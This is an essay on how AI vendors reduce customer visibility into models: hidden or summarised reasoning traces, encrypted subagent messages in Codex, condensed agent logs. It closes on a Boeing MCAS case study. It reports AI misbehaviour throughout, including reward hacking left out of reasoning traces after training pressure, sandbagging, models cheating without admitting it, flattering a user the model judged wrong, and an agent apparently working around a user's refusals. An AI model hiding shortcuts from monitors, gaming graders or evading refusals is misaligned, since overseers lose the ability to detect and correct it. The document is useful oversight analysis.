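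Removing a model can make errors harder to catch, as well as taking away a tone that some customers prefer. Suppose an accountant has spent weeks checking o3's answers to sales tax questions and has learned which kinds it gets wrong, and so which answers to check most carefully. That knowledge may not apply to GPT-5, even if GPT-5 is better on average, because a better model can still make mistakes on questions that the old one got right. The accountant needs time with both models to ask each the same questions and compare the answers. The sudden removal of o3 prevented this comparison.

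Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had failed for part of GPT-5's launch day and made the model seem much less capable than it was. Users who got a poor answer that day could not easily tell whether GPT-5 was weak or the router had sent their question to the wrong version. Letting users choose between Fast and Thinking largely solved this, because they can put the same question to both.

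Being able to choose a model therefore helped with oversight for people who had tested one for a particular job, but for most others it was a matter of taste or convenience. Software companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface were much less affected, because the older models remained available there. The accountant, who used the same models through ChatGPT, could not keep using them.

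### The case for fewer settings

Vendors have good reasons to dislike old settings. Advice and configurations stay in use long after the product has changed, and a value that worked well on one model may work badly on the next. Anthropic recommends experimenting with effort levels on Opus 4.7 "rather than just porting over an old setting". A fixed thinking budget can waste money on easy questions and cut off the reasoning on hard ones. The person who sets it usually can't tell in advance which kind will come up, but the model can adjust as it works.

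One higher-level control may also serve most people better than several technical ones. Altman reported in August 2025 that after the launch of GPT-5, the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of ChatGPT Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These people got a more capable kind of model without having to understand a menu of confusing names. Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, made a similar case for keyword matching in court. He testified that advertisers have to guess what people will type, and that doing so for millions of products would be an "undue burden".

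These are strong arguments for changing a default, but weaker ones for removing the alternative. OpenAI could send most ChatGPT messages through a router and still let an accountant choose a model, as it did a few days later. Google offered close variants with an opt-out for two years, so keeping the opt-out was feasible. If most advertisers were better off with close variants, they could have stayed with the default while the others kept opting out.

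Keeping every option makes a product harder to test. Ten on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations, and a vendor cannot test them all. Some settings also depend on how a particular model works. If Anthropic had let Opus 4.7 accept a thinking budget that had no effect, customers would have believed they were controlling something. An error is better because it shows the programmer that the setting has gone. Advertisers whose opt-out disappeared in 2014 got no error, and their ads began to appear on more searches.

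## Model reasoning shown as summaries or not at all

By default, customers who use Claude Opus 5.5 can't read any of its reasoning, though they pay for it. OpenAI and Google also withhold the full reasoning trace but offer customers a summary.

### From the trace to the screen

Suppose a developer at the payroll company asks its coding agent to update the overtime rules for Ohio. The model writes a few thousand words of reasoning. It lists the files that mention overtime, notes that Ohio shares a table with six other states, and concludes that editing the shared table will be quicker than creating a new one. It then edits the table, which changes the rules in all seven states.

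A developer who could read the raw trace would find the mistake in the sentence about the shared table. But the vendor may first have another model condense the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for programmers, a different model from the one the customer chose writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. The summary might read "Located the overtime settings and updated the relevant table," which is accurate but leaves out the other six states.

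If the customer doesn't ask for a summary, the newer Claude models return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software stores this copy and sends it back on the next turn, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* explains that OpenAI can keep the reasoning on its own servers between turns, so its customers don't have to send it back.

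| What the developer receives | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Where the model misread the request, what it assumed, which options it rejected | Anything that influenced the answer but never appeared in the text |
| Summary | The general approach, and sometimes the wrong turn | Details and doubts that the summarising model dropped |
| Progress updates | What the model has just found and plans to do next | Most of the reasons for the plan |
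| Empty field and encrypted copy | That the model reasoned, and roughly how much | Everything it wrote |

Some Claude models write short progress updates between actions for the person watching. On Opus 5.5, these updates are also blank by default. Anthropic warns that an application that used to display them will stop showing them, without any error message, until its programmer changes a setting. One option, still in beta, shows the updates and keeps the rest of the reasoning hidden.

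Even when the field is empty, the developer can roughly estimate how much the model reasoned by subtracting the length of the visible answer from the billed output, because Anthropic bills for the full trace. At Opus 5.5's prices, the reasoning for a request that uses 40,000 hidden tokens instead of the usual 2,000 costs 80 cents instead of 4. The developer may suspect that the model got stuck, but can't see where.

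Only Anthropic can read the encrypted copy, so it gives the payroll company little evidence of why its agent edited the table.

### How the three companies came to hide it

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding a model's reasoning in September 2024 with o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that a hidden reasoning trace could help the company monitor the model, for example for signs that it was manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if the model was free to write anything in the trace, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies or please users. The company also did not want to show users a trace without that training.

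OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison objected as a developer who builds on such models. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from distilling its models.

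In February 2025, OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. The model reviewed its own raw reasoning, removed unsafe content and simplified complex ideas, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). This made the reasoning easier to follow, but a developer looking for a bug may need the complicated passage that the model simplified.

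Google's decision was more of a shock because its customers had been reading the raw reasoning. AI Studio, its website for developers, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning until May 2025, when Google replaced it with summaries. A complaint on the company's forum, titled *Massive Regression*, drew more than a hundred likes and a long list of examples. Developers had used the traces to see how the model broke down a request, so they could correct a misreading on the next attempt. One wrote that the traces had made them feel like "an engineer again instead of a LLM slot machine addict". Another pointed out that customers could no longer check the number of tokens on their bill.

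Several also found the reasoning more candid than the answers. One described traces in which the model noted that the user was clearly wrong and then decided to praise them anyway. Someone who wants to know whether their code is any good would learn more from such a trace than from the praise.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the summaries were "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full. His reply addressed the worry that the model had become worse, but not the complaint that developers could no longer find its mistakes. He conceded that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He also expected that access to raw thoughts might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more work within their reasoning.

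Kilpatrick had a stronger case for summaries in the Gemini app, Google's assistant for the general public, where he said very few people read the reasoning. A summary is a sensible default for those users, but this doesn't explain why developers lost the raw text in a tool built for them. Another Google product manager promised in *Massive Regression* to give developers early notice of future changes and asked them to help improve the summaries, but did not promise to restore the raw text.

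In just over a year, Anthropic went from showing its models' full reasoning to leaving the reasoning field empty by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 that May, saying that only about 5% of reasoning traces were long enough to need one. In April 2026, it made an empty field the default with Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, had the same default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

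The company says that summaries prevent "misuse", a word the guide does not explain, and that leaving the field empty lets the answer start sooner because the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first. Leaving the field empty doesn't make the request cheaper.

When summaries are hidden by default, a programmer can add a setting that returns them, but no setting returns the raw trace. Some recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer if asked.

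*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared what vendors disclosed as of May 2026 and found that OpenAI's customers similarly received only reasoning summaries and token counts. In the multi-agent mode described earlier, even the summaries are missing. Google has likewise replaced raw thoughts with summaries and encrypted "thought signatures", which developers pass back when the model uses tools.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. In 2025 VentureBeat named DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as alternatives for companies that wanted to see the full reasoning. If the payroll company runs one of these, or a newer open-weight model that reasons in text, on its own machines, the trace appears there and the model's developer cannot withhold it. The company would need suitable hardware and might have to accept a less capable agent. If it used the same model through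 someone else's service, that service could still hide the trace.

### Would showing traces make them less honest?

The best argument for hiding traces is that showing them would eventually make them less informative. Customers who read the raw text will complain about rude remarks, false starts and alarming ideas, which gives the vendor a reason to train the model to write more presentable traces. But that training can change what the model writes without changing what it does. If the model learns to stop mentioning a shortcut but keeps taking it, the trace will no longer alert the people monitoring it.

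If customers dislike the tone of a reasoning summary, the vendor can adjust the summarising model and leave the trace alone. This is an advantage of Anthropic's arrangement, in which a separate model writes the summaries.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, gives evidence that pressure on a trace can have this effect (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

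During training, talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this visibility into the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

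The combined effect is worse than any one of these numbers indicates. Suppose shortcuts increase in proportion to the suspicious features, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The model mentions about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Shortcuts increase by about a quarter, but someone who counts only the mentions would think they had fallen by a tenth. The number of shortcuts that the trace does not reveal rises from 11 to 46.

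Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy seems right, although the evidence here is one small run and one comparison. The episode is a reason not to train traces to look acceptable, but it is a reason to hide them only if a vendor that shows its traces cannot resist training them that way.

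The accident is weak evidence on that point. The pressure came from Google's own training process, so hiding the trace from customers would not have prevented it. A vendor could also show its traces, warn that the text may be wrong or unpleasant, and publicly commit to putting no training pressure on them. Customers would have to trust that commitment, but they already have to trust OpenAI's statement that it does not train policy compliance into traces they can't see.

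In the same post, OpenAI credits some of o1's safety to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. This may be compatible with leaving the trace "unaltered", because a company can teach a model rules without punishing traces that break them. But even then, training partly shapes how the model reasons.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers can train models to produce traces that are easier to monitor. If that works reliably, the practice to avoid is rewarding traces for looking good, while rewarding them for revealing what the model is doing could be useful. But a vendor could confuse the two, because a trace that shows no bad behaviour looks the same whether the model has stopped misbehaving or only stopped mentioning it.

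### Restricted access to raw traces

Vendors could give unpolished reasoning traces to customers who need them for debugging or investigation, under a contract that forbids publishing the text or training other models on it. The general public would still see summaries. This would reduce the pressure to polish traces without hiding them from everyone.

In October 2025, Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* told customers to contact the company's sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed the full output of Claude 4 models. AWS's guide of the same name sent customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service to their account team. So Anthropic evidently thought it could show some customers the raw text without unacceptable risk.

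Large customers would probably benefit most, because they have account managers and can negotiate. They might also complain about what they read, and a complaint from one important client can matter more to a vendor than widespread approval on a forum. But professional users who had asked for raw text would have less reason to object to its tone, and the developers on Google's forum liked the traces because they were blunt.

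Access to individual traces after an accident would be a narrower alternative. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. To investigate, the payroll company would need only the reasoning from the session in which its agent edited the shared table. If its software had stored the encrypted copy of that reasoning, the company could send it to Anthropic and ask for a readable version.

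Anthropic already decrypts these copies and checks that they came from one of its models whenever a conversation continues, so it could confirm that the company had not tampered with the evidence. It might need to withhold passages with dangerous information, and someone would have to decide which incidents were serious enough. A competitor could stage many small "accidents" to collect traces, but limiting the number of requests would make that slow and expensive.

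### How much a trace reveals

All of this assumes that traces are worth reading, and they have exposed behaviour that people might otherwise have missed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that much of what is known about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could, comes from reading traces. From the final answer alone, sandbagging would often look like an honest failure.

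Traces help most when the action itself looks ordinary. Editing a table is a normal part of the payroll agent's job, so a log of the edit might not alarm anyone, but a sentence in the trace about changing seven states' rules should. A misleading trace is also especially harmful in these cases. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

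The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether models cheat, meaning that they pursue a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their traces, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* describes another case, in which Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. They found signs that the model was considering what an automated grader would check, but none of this appeared in the trace. This is a single example, but it shows that a trace can omit a consideration without stating anything false.

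Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning traces explain a model's answers. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning paired with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully checked reasoning. If the content of the steps affects the answer so little, a reader can't assume that the steps explain it.

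These experiments are a good reason not to treat a trace as a full explanation, but it can still be useful as a warning. Google's figures allow a rough estimate of how useful. Imagine that an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of its tasks and leaves 11.2% of those shortcuts out of its trace. Imagine also that the reader notices every mention and that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. The probability that a task with a clean trace involved a shortcut is then

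0.05 × 0.112 / (0.05 × 0.112 + 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

With the 36.4% rate from the end of Google's run, the probability falls to about 1.9%. If the reasoning field is empty, the developer learns nothing from it and the probability stays at 5%. So carefully reading even the damaged trace would cut the risk by more than half. The benefit would be smaller for a developer who skims, and for a model that leaves shortcuts out of its reasoning as often as AISI's findings suggest some do.

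A summary would fall somewhere in between. It can't restore what the trace omitted, and it can omit more. If the summarising model kept four out of five mentions of a shortcut, a reader of summaries would miss about 29% of shortcuts even at the start of Google's run, compared with 11% for a reader of the raw text. But the developer is far more likely to read three sentences than 30 pages. Kambhampati expects summaries to be easier to understand, but compares them to the tidy solution a teacher presents to the class after many false starts.

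A customer could get the benefits of both by giving the raw trace to a monitoring model and the summary to a person. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one advanced model to check another's actions and reasoning. Currently, only the vendor of a closed model can do this with the raw trace. The payroll company's own monitor has to work from the summary, even though the length of the raw trace would not be a problem for a monitoring model.

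Raw traces may also become less informative, regardless of what vendors show. AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

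One such decision is where the model does its reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. The more of its work a model does outside the text, the less people can learn from reading even a complete, unedited trace.

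## Logs of what AI agents did and were told

An action log is more reliable than a reasoning trace because the software around the model records each command as it runs. If the payroll company's agent deletes a file, the log includes the deletion even if the model never mentioned it.

The changes mentioned earlier to Claude Code's file display and to the instructions Codex gives its subagents both reduced how much of these records customers can see.

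### Tracing a fault

A coding agent works in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A program on the developer's machine carries it out and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. Each round adds entries to the log. OpenAI says Codex can export records of the network connections it allowed or blocked, as well as prompts, approvals and tool results.

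Suppose a developer at the payroll company asks the main agent to add an overtime rule and update the tests to match, where the tests are small programs that check whether pay is calculated correctly. The main agent gives the work on the tests to a subagent, and the next morning 40 tests are missing. To find out what went wrong, the developer compares the original request, the main agent's message to the subagent and the subagent's actions.

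| The developer asked | The main agent told the subagent | The subagent | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace the old tests" | "Replace the old tests" | Deleted 40 tests | The request |
| "Update the tests" | "Rewrite all the tests" | Deleted 40 tests | The delegation |
| "Update the tests" | "Update the tests" | Deleted 40 tests | The execution |

Each fault needs a different fix. If the developer's request was careless, the developer can word the next one better. If the main agent garbled a good request, the company can change its standing instructions on how to divide up work. If the subagent didn't follow clear instructions, the company might forbid deletions in that folder or switch to a stronger model.

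Developers also use this information while the agent is still working. If they see it open the wrong folder, they can stop it immediately instead of discovering the mistake in a log the next morning.

### Claude Code and "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to show each file's name as it read the file. Version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count, such as "Read 3 files". Users could still press Ctrl+O to see the details.

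Users objected for security and cost reasons. The summary "Read 3 files" doesn't show whether one of those files holds the payroll company's database passwords. The company also pays for the text the model reads and writes, so an agent that explores the wrong part of a program wastes money until somebody notices. The file names are often the first sign that the agent is looking in the wrong place.

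Boris Cherny of Anthropic argued that agents now run for longer and use more tools, so their full output can overwhelm a terminal window. If an agent opens 200 files in an hour, few people will read the list, and it pushes the more important code changes off the screen.

The keypress adequately replaced the old display for developers investigating afterwards, but not for those watching the agent work, who would have to press the key repeatedly just to learn whether anything was wrong.

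Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, as described earlier, to show file paths without the full reasoning. In the Hacker News thread under a comment by Cherny, one user replied that this was not the same as the old display and that Anthropic had "gotten rid of the value of a true 'verbose mode'". Another, who had thought they were the only person bothered by the missing file names, asked for at least an on-screen message, shown for a few days, explaining how to get the names back. Such a message would have taken Anthropic very little work and would have helped users who didn't follow the argument online.

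Anthropic has since taken a similar approach to the Claude Code screen that lists several sessions at once. Version 2.1.205 replaced the raw text of the latest tool call in each row with a headline written by a classifier, a model that labels what the session is doing. Opening a row shows the full status, including the exact question if the agent is waiting for an answer, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*.

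This is probably an improvement for someone supervising ten sessions, since nobody can follow ten streams of raw commands. But it adds another possible source of error. If the classifier labels the deletion of 40 tests "Updating tests", the developer has no reason to open that row.

Customers can rely less on the display by using hooks, their own commands that run whenever the agent uses a tool. The payroll company could write a hook that logs the path of every opened file and alerts its security staff if the password file appears. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) lists "expanded hooks and audit tools" in version 2.1.335, from early December 2026. Hooks suit a company with an administrator better than a lone developer who only wants to glance at the screen.

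Google has faced the same complaint about its coding agent, Antigravity. In *From IDE to Black Box*, a post on the company's forum, a user asked for clearer displays of code changes and terminal commands, and summed up the request as "AI-assisted development, not AI-hidden development". The user added that people learn to program partly by watching how the agent solves a problem, a point mostly missed in the Claude Code dispute.

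### One Codex message, before and after

The change at OpenAI went further, because users cannot restore the text with a keypress. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, from May 2026, recommended using Codex logs to find out why an agent acted as it did. Four weeks later, on 5 June, OpenAI merged code that encrypts part of that explanation.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives an example. Before the change, a developer could read in the log that the main agent had told a subagent to "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Afterward, the same field contained ciphertext.

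*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI as a local software agent. It runs in a terminal on the developer's machine, while the model that acts as the main agent runs on OpenAI's servers. When the model writes a task for a subagent, the servers encrypt the text before sending it to the developer's machine. Codex CLI stores the ciphertext, leaves the field for readable text empty, and sends the ciphertext back to start the subagent. The servers then decrypt it and give the subagent the instruction. The same thing happens when the main agent sends a subagent another message or more work.

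The encryption shipped on 8 June in version 0.138.0 as part of MultiAgentV2, a new system for running subagents. On 14 July, version 0.144.4 made that system the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's two larger models at the time. Luna, the smallest, stayed on the old system, which keeps messages readable. The switch that was supposed to turn encryption off had also failed to work for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has apparently moved that model back to the readable system, according to The Decoder.

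In the forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, one developer described testing the switch on Windows. Codex reported that the new system was off, but new sessions with Sol and Terra still used it. The cause was OpenAI's model catalogue, a file that assigns a system to each model and evidently overrode the user's setting. The developer restored the old system by editing a local copy of the catalogue. That copy goes out of date whenever OpenAI updates its models, and the edit might break Ultra, a mode in which the larger models delegate work without being asked.

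The discussion began with a complaint about losing the choice of model for subagents. Before GPT-5.6, a developer could have an expensive model plan the work and then give the routine parts to a cheaper one. Under the new system, subagents inherited the main agent's model by default, and another user found that a session could appear to have selected a cheaper model when it had not. That user restored the choice with a configuration setting, but reported that the command for inspecting subagents no longer worked with them. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to Codex, describes such a command, which opens a running subagent's thread.

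Some developers also reported that tasks failed because the subagent's side could not decrypt the message, even when both agents used the same model.

### What is known about the motive

OpenAI gave no reason when it merged the change. The removal was clearly deliberate, since another code change, "Clear encrypted agent task previews", removed the place where Codex would have displayed the text. OpenAI's motive is a matter of guesswork. Vaughan suggested in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) that OpenAI regards the instructions as proprietary, but ten days later, in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), thought the likely reason was to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions.

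The second explanation doesn't fit the design very well. The subagent receives its instructions in plain text after OpenAI decrypts them, so an attacker who can trick the subagent could still get it to repeat them.

Of the two motives mentioned earlier, privacy could explain why OpenAI would not want a readable copy on its own servers, but not why the customer can't keep one. Preventing distillation could explain both. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the worry would be understandable. Still, OpenAI's actual motive may be different.

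### The proposal for a readable copy

On 13 June Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened issue 28058 on GitHub, the site where OpenAI publishes the Codex code. He proposed that the subagent still receive its task in encrypted form, but that Codex also store a readable copy next to it in the session history and display that copy in the terminal.

Administrators could choose between encrypted messages only, encrypted messages with a readable copy, and plain text only. Vaughan explains that Codex would reject a message if its readable copy was empty. A limit of 8 KiB, or roughly 1,300 English words, would keep the logs from growing too large. Remizov also built a working version of Codex with these features. A company that used it would have to maintain it and add OpenAI's security fixes itself.

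The proposal's weakness is that Codex can't decrypt the message the subagent receives, so it can't check that the readable copy matches. If the main agent wrote "Update the tests" in the copy and "Rewrite all the tests" in the message, the developer would blame the subagent for the main agent's error. OpenAI could prevent this by copying the message on its own servers just before encrypting it. Even an unverified copy would be far more useful than ciphertext, since mismatches would probably be rare and mostly accidental.

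OpenAI does not appear to have accepted the idea. In a 25 July article with the same main title, Vaughan reported that an OpenAI contributor had declined the change because the protocol was "under development". That was a reasonable answer in July, since a company may not want to promise a log format it expects to change. Four days earlier, OpenAI had released version 0.145.0 with 356 changes, some of them meant to stabilise the new system.

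The answer has become less convincing with time. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) covers the versions from late October to 18 November and does not mention the readable messages returning. OpenAI's developer guide to its multi-agent mode covers the GPT-6.2 models released in mid-November and still describes encrypted messages between agents.

OpenAI improved other parts of the record during those weeks. Codex now keeps tool output searchable when a developer collapses the details of a finished task, and it can save a diagnostic file locally even where a company has disabled uploads. It also restores reasoning summaries when a developer replays a conversation.

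### What the remaining records can and cannot answer

The encryption covers a small part of what Codex records. A developer can still read which commands a subagent ran, what output they produced, which code it changed and what it reported back. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, rates the record of Codex's actions as visible, "albeit summarized", with a transcript mode for more detail. OpenAI's multi-agent mode for programmers also labels each output with the name of the agent that produced it, such as "/root/reviewer/tester".

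Organisations can collect these records centrally. Codex exports events in OpenTelemetry, an open format that many monitoring programs accept, so the payroll company can keep them on its own servers and search them together with its other security logs. Recording users' prompts has a separate setting, which the company should check first. OpenAI also supplies activity logs through its Compliance Platform, but its Codex manual lists that under the Enterprise and Edu plan, so a small firm on the Business plan would have to set up its own collection.

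This is enough for many faults. If a subagent deleted 40 tests after the developer wrote "replace the old tests", the request explains the result well enough. But when the request was sound, the last two rows of the table look identical. The developer sees "Update the tests", a block of ciphertext and 40 deletions, and can't tell whether the main agent or the subagent made the mistake.

If the main agent put the database password into its message to a subagent that never used it, the security staff would have no readable record that the password had been passed on. They also can't check whether the main agent passed on a developer's restrictions. If the developer wrote "don't touch the other six states" and a subagent changed one of them anyway, the staff couldn't tell whether the subagent had ignored the instruction or never received it.

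Long sessions leave another gap in the logs. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, OpenAI's servers condense the earlier part into an encrypted block that the developer can't read. This process, called compaction, predates the change to subagent messages. If the agent breaks a rule it received two hours earlier, the developer can't tell from the log whether compaction removed the rule.

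*Codex Is Still Open Source* draws a useful distinction between these kinds of hidden text. Reasoning and condensed conversations help a model decide what to do, while a message to a subagent sets another agent to work on the customer's files. Similarly, a manager's notes may stay private, but most companies would expect to be able to find the written order that led an employee to delete something. The comparison is limited because a main agent can write dozens of such orders an hour, most of them trivial. But that volume affects how many messages anyone will read much more than it affects whether the company should be able to look one up.

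Customers have a few ways around the gap, but none is very good. Vaughan suggests telling the main agent to write each task into a file before delegating it. The model may skip this step, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare the file with the real message. He also suggests requiring approval before Codex creates a subagent, so that the developer can read the task in the approval prompt. This is unlikely to work, because the text is already encrypted when it reaches the developer's machine. Vaughan warns that, for the same reason, a hook would capture only ciphertext.

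The company could also turn off subagents using a setting in Codex. This would prevent delegation errors, but large jobs would take longer. In July, developers could instead choose Luna, which did weaker work on hard problems. Rerunning the failed task on Luna would produce readable messages, but they would not be the messages from the original run, and Luna may divide the work differently.

Being unable to read delegation messages matters more to companies that are legally required to keep logs than to hobbyists. For everyone without that requirement, how much it matters depends mainly on how often delegation is the cause when something goes wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that for Sol and Terra, because doing so would require reading the messages.

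### What practitioners ask for

*Let the Agent Do It?* offers some evidence on what people who use these agents at work want to see. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Half were in Sweden, and two-thirds used Claude Code. The researchers then based a survey on the interviews, and 115 people completed it. Eight of them had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 received the questions on permissions and records.

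| Of the 107 respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Want lasting information or audit logs | 57.9% |
| Want finer controls over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| Want more transparency about what the agent does | 47.7% |
| Want to see what the agent has accessed | 45.8% |
| Sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The top two figures differ by only two people. They also measure different wishes, since a log helps after an incident and a finer control prevents one. One respondent connected the two in a written comment, saying they wanted to confine the agent to chosen folders and tools so that they would not have to pay attention all the time.

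The last row is relevant to the dispute over Claude Code. About a quarter of respondents watch which files an agent reads, so Anthropic had some basis for thinking that most users could do without a running list of file names. But nearly half want to see what the agent has accessed. A short default display with an easy way to bring the names back would suit both groups. Anthropic eventually came close to that with verbose mode, but the change hurt users who relied on that mode for the other details it showed.

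Even people who rarely read a log may want one after an accident. One interviewee wanted "everything to always be logged somewhere", including the commands, as an audit trail. Another imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been. The researchers conclude that vendors should make the important entries easier to find, because adding more text alone would not help.

Some of the interviews show what users could learn from a good log. One participant refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The participant suspected that it had found a way round the refusals but couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had set. A list of the commands it ran would have made that much easier to check. Another participant, who had several agents working at once, said of the instructions that the subagents were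 using, "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

The survey is better evidence that many users want records than it is for the exact percentages. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. Respondents ticked wishes on a prepared list without having to give anything up in return. The survey also can't separate Codex users from Claude Code users, so it doesn't show whether the encryption made anyone want logs more.

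Of all 115 respondents, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had at times doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Many evidently held both views, and a log would let them check which was right.

### Agents that shop and book

Developers can at least inspect their own files. Someone who asks a personal agent to book a hotel can check much less of what the agent did, because most of its work happens on other companies' websites.

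OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company introduced on 13 November 2026. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Notes de la versió* (2026), the Catalan page of its release notes. The dot and the merchant never see the real card number. The user's approval is a good safeguard against a purchase they didn't want at all.

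The approval screen is less help when a purchase is wrong in some other way. Suppose a user asks for a quiet room that they can cancel, and the dot books one that they can't. The screen lists what the user is about to buy and the price, but not which hotels the dot considered, why it rejected them, or what personal details it typed into their websites. To find out whether the dot ignored the request or the hotel's page was misleading, the user would need a record of those steps, kept at least until the deadline for disputing the payment.

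It is unclear whether Dots or Muse, Meta's competing agent, gives users such a record. A list of purchases would not be enough, because an agent can do harm without spending money, for example by giving the user's home address to a site they would not have trusted.

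## Approvals, overrides and stop controls

A log helps after the damage is done, but to prevent damage, someone has to step in while the product is running. That person needs more than a stop button. They must know that the automatic function exists, notice in time that it is going wrong, be able to switch it off without losing the controls they need, and then be able to do the job by hand.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a failed override, because two crashes that killed 346 people led to official investigations and the release of many internal records. Boeing was the vendor, the airlines were the principals and the pilots were the overseers.

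### How MCAS worked

In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus, Boeing decided to put bigger engines on its existing 737, the 737 NG, instead of designing a new plane. The engines did not fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Extra thrust could push the nose higher and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one required test manoeuvre, a tight turn with the nose high, the control column also resisted less as pilots pulled it back.

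Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser, which is called trimming, with electric thumb switches. As a backup, they can turn a cockpit wheel that moves the stabiliser by cable.

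The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 false readings from a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 triggered MCAS four times, and that plane crashed six minutes after takeoff.

### Why the manual left it out

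At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. According to the minutes, if they presented it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older automatic function.

In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign.

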